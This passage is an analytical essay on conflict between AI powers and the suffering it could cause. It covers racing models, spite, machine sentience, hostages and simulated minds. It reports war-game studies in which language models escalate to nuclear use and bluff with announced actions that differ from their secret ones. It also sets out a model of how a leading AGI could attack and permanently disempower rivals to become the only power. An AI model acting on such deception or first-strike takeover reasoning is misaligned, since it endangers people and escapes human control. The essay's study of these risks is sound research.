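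Even a shift towards defence wouldn't necessarily reduce the harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and any wars are large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. In this model, when offence has a large advantage, a small improvement in defence can therefore make things worse before a larger one makes them better.

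*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more generally that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance and that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. Its example is anti-ballistic missiles, which are defensive but can be very destabilizing. A power that could shoot down the missiles its rival had left after a surprise attack would have less to fear from attacking first. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position on whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely.

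### Racing

Competitors may also cause a disaster by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

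Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. The leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1:

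- If *e* is 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.
- If *e* is 0.4, it can afford 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.
- If *e* is 0.2 or less, it can take every precaution, because the other team would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one.

More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if willingness to take risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information also increases it. Teams are most cautious when they know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. Bargaining theory suggests that openness between rivals can remove a cause of war, but in this model it also lets a trailing team see how many precautions it must drop to catch up.

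The model doesn't assume the racers are human, so it could also describe AIs racing to build more powerful successors. An AI would also have reason to be careful, since a badly made successor might not share its goals. But enmity could be greater among AIs than among human teams. People whose team loses may still live well if the winner's AI is safe, while an AI that wants only paperclips gains nothing when a rival succeeds in making thumbtacks.

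The model also assumes that the race has one winner and that the teams can't make deals. AIs that could bind themselves to a deal might share the prize, which would reduce *e*, or slow down. If no lead were ever decisive, the rivals would be in an arms race that might never end, which the model doesn't describe. It also doesn't estimate the probability of a real disaster, because nobody knows how to measure skill or safety on its scale.

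Racing makes an accident more likely but doesn't determine how much suffering the accident would cause. A disaster counts as 0 for every team in the model, whether it kills everyone at once or produces an AI that torments people for a million years. Before any accident, the main harm from a race is waste, unless the racers drive sentient workers harder or run painful experiments on sentient minds to get ahead.

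### How selection can favour spite

Competition could also produce agents that want to hurt each other, unlike those discussed so far. Suppose AIs A and B each have 10 points, and A can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of B's. If it does, A ends up with 9 points and B with 5, so A is worse off than before but has the higher score. If a developer copies whichever AI scores higher, the next generation will consist of AIs like A.

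Spite is a willingness to accept a loss in order to make another agent worse off. Clifton and colleagues cite research on how evolution can favour it, going back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1970. They suspect that AI training could also favour it if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents. They recommend finding and removing training environments that reward spite, as long as this doesn't make the agents less competitive.

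Spite gives less of an advantage as the number of rivals grows. If A has 100 rivals with 10 points each and hurts one of them in the same way, it moves ahead of that rival but falls behind the other 99. A gains on its rivals' average score only if it has fewer than 5 rivals. Selection for spite should therefore be stronger among a handful of great AI powers than in a population of trillions, unless each member of that population competes mainly with a few neighbours.

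Larger populations might produce a different kind of aggression. Clifton and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Choi and Bowles, whose simulations showed that generosity within a group and hostility to outsiders could evolve together, although neither would have survived alone. The hostility led to conflicts between groups, and generous groups did better in them. AI copies that sacrificed themselves for one another might face similar pressure to be hostile to everyone else.

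Even mild spite makes peace harder to reach. In the first bargaining example, both sides preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70 units to war. If each side counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to itself, that range shrinks to about 57–63 units. If each counts it as a loss of a whole unit, only a split of 60 to 40 remains, and it is no better than war for either side. A small disagreement about who would win could then be enough to start a fight.

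Spite can make harm an end in itself, but the harm that selection for spite favors is lowering a rival's score. Causing pain doesn't do that unless it also deprives the rival of resources. An AI shaped in this way might want to wreck power stations and delete copies of its rival, which would cause waste and death. It would set out to cause suffering only if its dislike of a rival's success had developed into a wish to see the rival suffer, and no one knows how likely that is.

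### Losing what is valuable through competition

Selection can also do harm without making anyone hostile. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines human minds running on computers that can copy and redesign themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules because doing so is efficient, until nothing conscious is left. In another, minds that spend time on play, art or friendship make fewer copies than minds that only work, and gradually disappear. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, only a singleton could prevent these outcomes.

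These scenarios differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. A civilization with no conscious members might be a terrible loss, but it would contain no suffering. A civilization of conscious workers might contain a vast amount of suffering if fear or pain made them work harder, or very little if the most productive minds enjoyed working. Selection favours the minds that get the work done, and nobody has shown that those minds would be miserable.

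AIs may also be better able than animals to resist this kind of selection. They could copy their goals exactly and check their descendants for changes. An AI with patient goals could compete as hard as any other while resources were still unclaimed, and later spend its share on what it valued. This would be difficult if the competition never ended, or if caring about anything besides growth was a permanent disadvantage.

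### Civilizations spread across space

Torres (2018), in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks*, combines selection with the security dilemma. Settlers on different worlds would develop different bodies, minds and ideologies. No government could keep the peace among them, because even a message might take years to arrive. Each civilization would have weapons that could destroy others and little idea of what the others intended, so each would have a reason to strike first. Torres expects constant fear and catastrophic wars, and concludes that people should delay colonizing space as long as possible.

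In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonies in the solar system would be close enough to fight, and that a colony able to steer asteroids away from its own world could also steer them towards someone else's.

Torres and Deudney wrote about humans and their descendants. AI settlers could carry exact copies of their makers' goals, so they might diverge more slowly. But if those goals were indexical, such as "that I control the most territory", even perfect copies would have a reason to fight each other.

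Distance may also protect civilizations in different star systems from each other. An attacker would have to send its forces across light years, relying on information years out of date, and the defender could draw on the energy of a whole star. Conquest would also bring little benefit, since the attacker could hardly ship the captured energy home and might find empty star systems easier to take.

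This reply is stronger against wars of conquest than against wars started out of fear. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that an offence-defence balance always depends on the attacker's goal. Capturing a distant star system might be nearly impossible, while wrecking a planet might take only a fast projectile that gave little warning. A civilization could protect itself by spreading across thousands of habitats, since an attacker that missed some of them would face retaliation. If distance does favour defence, the greatest danger would be between neighbours in a single solar system, which is where Deudney sees it.

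Torres calls the result a suffering risk, but much of the harm would be sudden death. Severe suffering would come mainly from slower wars and from living in constant dread, if the inhabitants could feel dread.

### War games between language models

Experiments with existing AI systems give some evidence about whether artificial rivals would escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulated games in which one language model played all eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models sometimes cited deterrence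 or the advantage of striking first in their written reasoning.

Simple changes can weaken this tendency. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful opening with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, average escalation fell by 57% and nuclear attacks stopped. Making the model's output less random reduced average escalation by 48%. If fewer than fifty extra words can change behaviour this much, the original results are probably weak evidence of a settled disposition. Different words might also make a model more aggressive.

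In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Chance sometimes made a nuclear-level action more severe than the player had intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

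At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. When one side took nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it became far more aggressive and won 75% of its games when there was one.

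Much of this may be due to the rules. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, so conceding meant losing it. The prompts also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, the players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". One leader's written profile described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The games show that these models can bluff, exploit a reputation and talk themselves into escalating when escalation is rewarded, but not how often they would escalate if a settlement could leave both sides better off.

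A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found more restraint. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, each recommending a course of action to a named country. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using them in under 2%. On average, they recommended threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases.

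GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but, like the other models, almost never recommended using them in the benchmark. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate during a game but only one when answering a single question. Still, the gap suggests that a model's behaviour depends heavily on whether it is advising someone or trying to beat a rival. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been more cautious.

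The players in these experiments could not inspect each other's code or sign a treaty that neither could break, so the results are a better guide to the period when AIs are first gaining power than to a mature civilization that has learned to make binding agreements. The experiments also measure only how far a conflict escalates, not how much anyone would suffer in it.

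## Whether war between AIs would hurt anyone who can suffer

A war between AIs adds to expected suffering only if it affects someone sentient, meaning someone who can have experiences that feel good or bad. If two machines without feelings destroyed each other's factories on an empty planet, nobody would suffer, however far the fighting escalated. But the fighters might be sentient, and a war could also harm digital minds in the systems under attack, humans and animals caught between the sides, hostages, and minds that one side simulates to study the other.

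### Suffering, death and frustrated goals

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips loses a war, and the winner melts down its stock. The AI has failed at the one thing it cared about, but if it feels nothing, it doesn't suffer. Philosophers who think welfare consists in getting what one wants might still say the defeat was bad for the AI, even though it would add nothing to expected suffering.

A sentient AI can also die without suffering. If an attack instantly cuts its power, it feels nothing as it stops. It may still lose a long and happy future, which could be a terrible loss. If someone later restores a backup from an hour before the attack, it may lose only an hour of memories. Whether the restored AI is the same individual is a hard question, but the answer doesn't change how much anyone suffered. But the AI would suffer if it dreaded the attack beforehand, or if the damage left it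 running in a distressing state.

Survival can be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which most of the severely ill hospital patients rated relying on a feeding tube as worse than dying. Backups could expose an AI to a far worse fate, because a captor with a copy of a sentient enemy could torment it, reset it and start again, or do this to a thousand copies at once. Deleting every copy would prevent that suffering.

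### Three views of machine sentience

To be sentient, a system has to be conscious, meaning that it has experiences, and it has to find some of them pleasant or unpleasant. A mind that saw colours but was indifferent to everything would be conscious but unable to suffer.

Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, describes two leading families of views about which physical systems are conscious. One is computational functionalism, which holds that any system that carries out the right kind of computation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Global workspace theory fits this view. It links consciousness to a shared "workspace" of limited capacity that connects many specialized parts of the mind. Even if functionalists are right, ordinary digital computers might be unable to perform the necessary computations, though Butlin thinks they could probably reproduce broad features such as a workspace.

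Biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a living substrate. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that a conscious artefact may have to resemble living systems more closely than conventional computers do, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that such views would rule out consciousness in all current AI systems.

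Integrated information theory belongs to neither family. *Consciousness in the Brain* explains that, under this theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another and doesn't in principle require biological material. The same program might therefore be conscious on one machine and not on another.

| Possible victims | If the right computation is enough | If only living systems can feel | If physical causal structure matters |
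|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that fight | Perhaps sentient, depending on how they process information | Sentient only if they contain living tissue | Depends on their hardware |
| Digital minds in attacked systems | Probably sentient if they are faithful copies of human brains, less clear for simple workers | Not sentient | Depends on their hardware |
| Humans and animals | Humans and many animals are sentient | Humans and many animals are sentient | Humans and many animals are sentient |
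| Hostages | Living or digital hostages could suffer | Only living hostages could suffer | Living hostages could suffer, and so could machines with the right structure |
| Simulated enemies | Sentient if the simulation reproduces the relevant processing | Not sentient | Depends on the machine that runs the simulation |

Butlin reports an argument that an AI might have some of the physical properties that make up human consciousness but lack others, so that it would be neither true nor false that it was conscious. Nobody could then work out the AI's expected suffering, even with perfect information about how it worked.

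### What assessments of existing AI systems show

Asking an AI whether it is in pain tells us little about whether it is. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Butlin discusses this as the gaming problem, in which an AI may behave like a human for very different reasons. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) also discusses mimicry.

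Butlin, Long and their co-authors (2023) instead examined how AI systems work. They used several scientific theories of consciousness to derive "indicator properties", such as having a global workspace, and checked recent systems for them. Their analysis suggested that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious barrier to building a conscious one. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that they took computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, so a biological naturalist has little reason to accept that there is no obvious barrier. The follow-up to the 2023 paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses indicators to adjust the probability that a given system is conscious.

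In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the probability that a system is conscious without choosing one theory of consciousness. Their model includes 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 indicators. Experts judged which indicators each system had, and the perspectives were weighted using a small pilot survey. The evidence was against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively. It was much stronger against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens and very strongly favoured it in humans.

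*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* gives a likelihood ratio of 0.43 for the 2024 language models, which means the evidence is 0.43 times as likely if the models are conscious as if they aren't. To update a starting probability, one multiplies its odds by this ratio. A probability of 1 in 6 is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.086, which is a probability of about 8%. Someone who started at 50% would end up at about 30%, so the final probability depends heavily on the starting one.

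Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, identifies two deeper problems. First, nobody can check probabilities of AI consciousness against known cases, as we check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, because nobody has independently established that any AI is conscious. Second, the indicators come mainly from research on humans and other animals. A workspace might accompany consciousness in a brain but not in a computer, and more research on brains alone wouldn't settle the question.

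Expert opinion varies just as widely. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the probability of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already conscious.

These estimates concern consciousness, so they are at most upper limits on the probability that an AI can suffer. Research on AI suffering is at an early stage, though *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions a 2024 catalogue by Campero of indicators for pleasant and unpleasant experience. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) describes a recent claim that language models have an internal "pain axis" and seek relief from it. Other researchers then found significant confounds in the evidence about what caused the relief-seeking behaviour.

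The assessments also cover only a few existing designs, while an AI civilization could contain detailed copies of human brains. A low probability for a 2024 chatbot is therefore no reason to assume that no digital mind could suffer.

### The AIs that fight

*Sentient AI in robots and agents* relays a list of obstacles to consciousness in current language models: little recurrence (information looping back through the network), no global workspace and no unified agency. A fighting AI might overcome some of these. To operate alone for months, it might have to combine reports from many sensors, keep track of its own damage and stick to one plan. But most of the machines in an AI war might be more like a missile's guidance system, which would need to do much less.

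Even a conscious fighter would suffer only if something about the war felt bad to it, such as damage, fear or the loss of comrades. If developers trained a fighter in a million simulated battles, and it hurt to lose them, its training could contain more suffering than the war itself. Like other harm from an arms race, suffering in training would count as suffering from conflict even if the war never happened.

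An AI commander might have little reason to spare its fighters if it could replace any of them with a copy. Hoel compares AIs to ants, wasps and aphids, whose individuals serve the group, and suggests that life in a machine civilization could be brutal for the same reason.

If the biological view is right, conventional machines can't suffer in battle, but weapons containing living tissue might. Researchers have already connected cultures of living neurons to a simulated game. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* notes that such cultures changed their activity and performance when linked to a task through feedback, but that this doesn't show whether they felt anything.

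### Digital minds in the systems under attack

A data centre might house minds that have no part in the war, such as copies of human brains or software workers that run a factory. A functionalist would expect a faithful copy of a human brain to suffer much as a human would. Whether simple workers would suffer is harder to know. Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more sufferers an indifferent AI is likely to create. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, there may be far fewer sufferers.

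The amount of suffering also depends on the method of attack. A bomb that destroyed the computers would end all experience in them at once. A computer virus could be much worse for the residents, because it might leave them running with corrupted memories, malfunctioning simulated bodies or no way to contact anyone.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, it is unclear how feasible it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If the workers were already miserable before the war, the war would be responsible only for the suffering it added, such as the strain of working harder to produce weapons. An attack that painlessly destroyed them would reduce total suffering. Most people would still consider such an attack an atrocity, so an overall moral assessment would have to count the deaths separately.

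### Humans and animals

There is little doubt that humans can suffer, and Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council to support the view that all vertebrates can at least feel pain. None of the three views of machine sentience gives reason to doubt this. To suffer in a war between AIs, humans and animals only have to survive until AIs rule and be close enough for the war to affect them.

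AIs wouldn't need breathable air, clean water or farmland, so they might take little care to protect the humans and animals that do. A war over energy could darken the sky over crops, or cut off humans who depended on an AI power for food and medicine. Starvation and untreated injuries would cause far more suffering per death than an explosion that killed people before they noticed it. Many wild animals would go hungry or fall ill in peacetime too, so for them only the suffering added by the war counts.

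Humans and animals are the most certain victims, but they may not be the most numerous. They need a habitable environment, while digital minds could run anywhere with enough energy and hardware. If digital minds can suffer, a single large data centre might contain more potential victims than all the humans and animals on Earth.

### Hostages

A threat to create suffering depends on the target believing that the hostages can suffer, so the threatener has a reason to choose hostages whose sentience the target doesn't doubt. These could be humans or animals if the target accepts the biological view, or digital minds if the target is a functionalist. The odds that a typical AI is sentient are therefore a poor guide to the odds that a hostage is.

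The choice between living and digital hostages would still affect the scale of the harm. Living hostages need food and space and take time to breed, while a digital mind might be as easy to copy as any other file. A threatener that could use only living hostages would probably have to make smaller threats or devote far more resources to them.

The target's beliefs could also be wrong. It might give up resources to save machines that felt nothing if it wrongly accepted functionalism, or ignore a threat against billions of minds that could suffer if it wrongly rejected it. AIs much more capable than humans might settle which theory is true, but that knowledge would help those making threats as well as those trying to protect minds from them.

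If a threatener creates hostages to hurt them, all their suffering counts as suffering from conflict, because they would not exist without the threat. If it captures minds that already exist, the conflict accounts only for the suffering added to what they would have had anyway.

### Simulated enemies

Sotala and Gloor discuss how a superintelligence might simulate humans in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in different situations to study how they behave, and then destroy them. An AI at war could do this to an enemy's citizens to learn when they would surrender. It could also interrogate a captured copy of an enemy, resetting the copy after each failed attempt so that it never knew what it had already been asked.

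Simulated minds can suffer only if the simulation reproduces whatever consciousness depends on. A forecast of how many citizens would flee a city could use statistics without simulating any minds. Predicting one general's decisions might require a model of the general's thinking, and a functionalist might regard a detailed enough model as another person. On the biological view, simulating the general's pain would not create any pain.

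Some of these simulations might take place long before a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a civilization might simulate the evolution of other intelligent species to avoid harmful encounters with them. Such simulations might include many generations of suffering animals. The civilization might leave the pain in because removing it would make the results less accurate or take extra effort.

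Peace wouldn't necessarily prevent the suffering of simulated minds, since AIs might also simulate each other to check whether they would keep their promises. War is responsible for this suffering only if the AIs could have made and kept peace without running the simulations.

### If the AIs feel nothing

Bostrom imagines a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody there to benefit, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. If no AIs were conscious, a war between them might be morally no worse than a collision between driverless trucks.

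A war between AIs that cannot feel would cause the fighters no suffering, and it would cause none at all if no one else in the civilization could feel either. But a civilization ruled entirely by AIs without feelings could still contain humans, animals or sentient digital minds, and a war could hurt all of them.

Threats to create suffering are an even greater problem for the argument. An AI without feelings might still have been given the goal of preventing suffering, and it might pursue that goal as effectively as any other. A rival AI, also without feelings, could threaten to create minds that suffer unless the first gave in. If the first AI refused and the rival carried out its threat, a conflict between two AIs that can't suffer would cause suffering where there had been none. The argument therefore works only if nobody in the civilization can suffer and nobody has a reason to create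 someone who can.

Hoel proposes designing AIs to be "qualiaphobic", or as unsuitable for consciousness as possible under any theory, to ensure that they feel nothing. Designers could make an AI more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and does almost nothing in between. They could also break up whatever unity a conscious mind might need, or make the AI fail the conditions for consciousness set by the most popular current theories. Hoel gives combat drones as an example of machines that do work we might not want to impose on a conscious being.

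Qualiaphobic designs could protect fighters and digital workers, and rival powers might adopt them willingly if they were just as effective. Developers who would never admit that their AIs might be conscious could still use such designs as a precaution. But the designs wouldn't protect hostages, since a threatener who wants to create suffering would choose a different one. They might not protect simulated enemies either, if predicting an enemy accurately required the processing that these designs leave out.

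### Whether fighters would feel pain because pain is useful

The opposite argument is that AIs would build fighters that can suffer because pain makes fighters more effective. Pain makes an animal pull away from danger and learn to avoid it. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have produced pain because it is the simplest way to guide behaviour, in which case a superintelligence might build worker robots that feel it too. Fighters also have to protect themselves, so the argument seems to apply to them at least as well.

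Sotala and Gloor also draw on a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive emotions encourage exploration and play, which build skills and relationships over time. An AI creating obedient subordinates might have little use for positive emotions, so its fighters could feel fear and pain without any joy.

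Pain is useful to animals, but that doesn't show that an engineer would need to build it into a machine. Evolution could only modify the nervous systems animals already had, while an engineer can start afresh. An AI-controlled fighter plane could receive a report that its left wing was 40% damaged and change course without feeling anything unpleasant. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* argues more generally that a machine's ability to learn from feedback doesn't establish that it feels anything. It also warns against concluding that a conscious animal doesn't need the processes involved in such learning.

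Training methods give another reason for doubt. Suppose developers train a fighter in exercises of fixed length, scoring each step −10 if the fighter gets hit and 0 otherwise. If they add 10 to every score, the fighter gets 0 for a hit and 10 for staying safe. Every strategy's total rises by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the same. Nobody knows whether a negative score would feel worse than a positive one, but the fighter wouldn't need negative scores to learn to avoid being hit.

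Pain can also be a disadvantage in battle. A wounded soldier may freeze, flee or surrender, and a commander with many copies might prefer fighters that ignored damage and completed the mission. Pain would be more useful in a machine that was expensive, hard to replace and out of contact with its commander for years. Even then, we would need evidence that a painful warning worked better than an equally urgent painless one.

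### How much the odds matter

Nobody knows which machines can suffer, so people have to decide what to do before finding out. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2024 for precautions proportionate to the probability of sentience, a view described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some existing precautions require little effort. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its documentation for the model Opus 4, and lets some models end persistently abusive conversations. *When Should We Protect AI?* goes further and links different levels of evidence to specific duties towards AI systems.

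An AI power at war could take similar precautions by using fighters that are very unlikely to be sentient, or by shutting down captured minds instead of leaving them running in distress. It would have more reason to do this if its rivals did the same. Overestimating sentience is also risky, because a power that treated every machine as if it might suffer would be easier to extort.

The table applies different probabilities to an invented war. As before, one unit is a year of severe suffering for one being. The war involves:

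- 1 million AI fighters, each of which would suffer for a hundredth of a year, or about four days, if it could suffer at all
- 10 million digital minds in attacked systems, for a hundredth of a year each
- 20,000 humans and other vertebrates, for half a year each
- 1 million digital hostages, for ten years each, after a threat fails and the threatener carries it out
- 100 million simulated minds, for a hundredth of a year each

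Hoel reports that recent estimates of the probability that AI is conscious range from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions, so the columns use these two figures and one in between. Humans and other vertebrates count as certainly sentient in every column.

| Possible victims | Units if all are sentient | Expected units if each digital class has a 1% chance of sentience | Expected units at 10% | Expected units at 80% |
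|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fighters | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Digital minds in attacked systems | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Humans and other vertebrates | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Digital hostages | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Simulated minds | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 11,120,000 | 121,100 | 1,121,000 | 8,898,000 |

Making the fighters incapable of suffering would reduce the total by less than 0.1% in every column. The hostages account for most of the total because the example assumes there are many of them and they suffer for years. If the threatener never carried out its threat, the total in the 10% column would fall from 1,121,000 to 121,000.

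The classes may differ in how likely they are to be sentient. If the simulated minds had a 1% chance of being sentient and the hostages had an 80% chance, because the threatener had chosen them for their sentience, the hostages would account for an even larger share. If the threatener instead used 10,000 living animals for ten years each, it would cause 100,000 units of suffering even if no machine could feel anything.

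The averages also hide how much the possible outcomes differ. If a single theory determines whether each digital class can suffer, the 10% column means a 90% chance that the war causes 10,000 units of suffering and a 10% chance that it causes 11,120,000.

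## How one AI power could come to rule, and what conflict would remain

A single AI power firmly in control would have no rival to fight. But it might have to win a war to gain control, and it could later break apart or meet another civilization. An estimate of the suffering expected from rule by one power has to include these possible conflicts.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that the first AGI will end up as the only power. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, the first AGI (the leader) tries to disable the next one (the follower) before the follower can protect itself. The model has four parameters, each a length of time:

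- Takeoff time is how long a new AGI needs before it is pursuing its goals independently and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long an AGI then needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence that stops any such attack.

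The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe once the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels out, and a single power results if attack time is shorter than lag time plus defence time. The head start therefore helps the attacker. If attack and defence each took ten days, the leader would win with any lag.

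Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases in which each of the times follows a bell curve around an average. They give no unit, but we can think of the figures as days.

| | Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Probability of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

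With the long lag, the follower's defence would be ready 57 days too late on average. With the short lag, it would be ready 12 days early, and the leader would win only if the times were far from their averages.

Both results are nearly certain because the times in the model typically stray from their averages by only 1 to 3 days (their standard deviations). With standard deviations of 6 days for the lag and 12 for the attack, the probability of a single power in the short-lag case would rise from 0.3% to about 19%. Nobody can estimate these times to within a few days, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for forecasting.

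Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think a single power is more likely, partly because cyberattacks may be quicker to prepare than defences when neither side has invested much. In an example where the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, they put the probability at 92% or more.

### When the assumptions fail

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AGIs. If the leader needed 10 days and the follower 20, the lag would effectively be 10 days longer.

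How an AGI's abilities grow during takeoff could also matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which an AI at human level takes nine months to start driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. With a six-month lead, it would be superintelligent three months before its rival started driving most of its own improvement. This gap makes no difference in the simple model, where a finished defence stops every attack, however capable the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would matter if the result depended on the two sides' relative capability.

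The simple model also assumes that the leader always attacks. In a more complex version, the leader first weighs what it could gain and lose. Suppose it values victory at 1 and leaving its rival alone at 0.5. If it values a failed attack at 0.3, it attacks whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 29%. If retaliation would lower that value to −1, it attacks only when it thinks its chance is above 75%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

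A single AI is less likely to come to rule when it has more rivals, because the leader has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only 33% of the time. AGIs that don't know whether they are ahead also have more reason to defend themselves, since a faster rival may already be preparing to strike. In bargaining theory, by contrast, not knowing a rival's strength is a cause of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that better information prevents conflict only if the parties can make a bargain and keep it.

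Their models assume that AGIs can't make binding promises. They argue that the follower gains nothing by making concessions, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. If AGIs could make binding promises, the leader might prefer profitable trade to an attack, and several powers would remain. Or the AGIs might agree to merge into a single power without an attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein circulated the paper as a draft for comment. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists the paper without a journal but names one for another of his papers. Goldstein's later article on war between humans and AI centres on bargaining.

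### Reasons to expect many powers

Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) suggests that a multipolar future is more likely. An AI that improves itself can turn a small lead into a decisive one only if its capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so an AI with a six-month lead could train only one or two successors before a rival began the same process. Obtaining more chips and electricity also takes months or years, however clever the AI is.

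Some older predictions had AIs doubling their capability within seconds or hours. Millidge says these assumed that an AI would think at about the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of operations a second. Current models produce at most a few thousand tokens, or word fragments, a second.

The returns to self-improvement also matter. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's, using invented growth rates and a one-year head start for the leader.

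| Returns to self-improvement | After the follower's 1st year | After its 4th year | After its 9th year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (capability grows with the square of time) | 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Proportional (capability doubles every year) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Increasing (growth itself speeds up until it runs away) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2, then rising without limit within a year |

Millidge suspects that AIs that improve themselves would see diminishing returns, since each equal improvement in a language model's predictions takes about twice the resources of the last. But he admits there is no direct evidence about such AIs. They might learn new skills without retraining, or quickly improve the software around the model.

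An AI that never gained a decisive advantage might still grow faster than its rivals until it could overwhelm them. Millidge thinks the others would foresee this and ally against it, as players do in strategy games. The leader could beat any one of them but not all of them together. In the games he describes, however, the alliances usually settle into two evenly matched blocs that fight until the end. If AIs did the same, they would prevent a singleton but end up in endless war, one of the worst multipolar outcomes for anyone who could suffer.

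Games are weak evidence, partly because players usually care only about winning. Millidge points out that AIs could instead agree to share the universe in proportion to their power.

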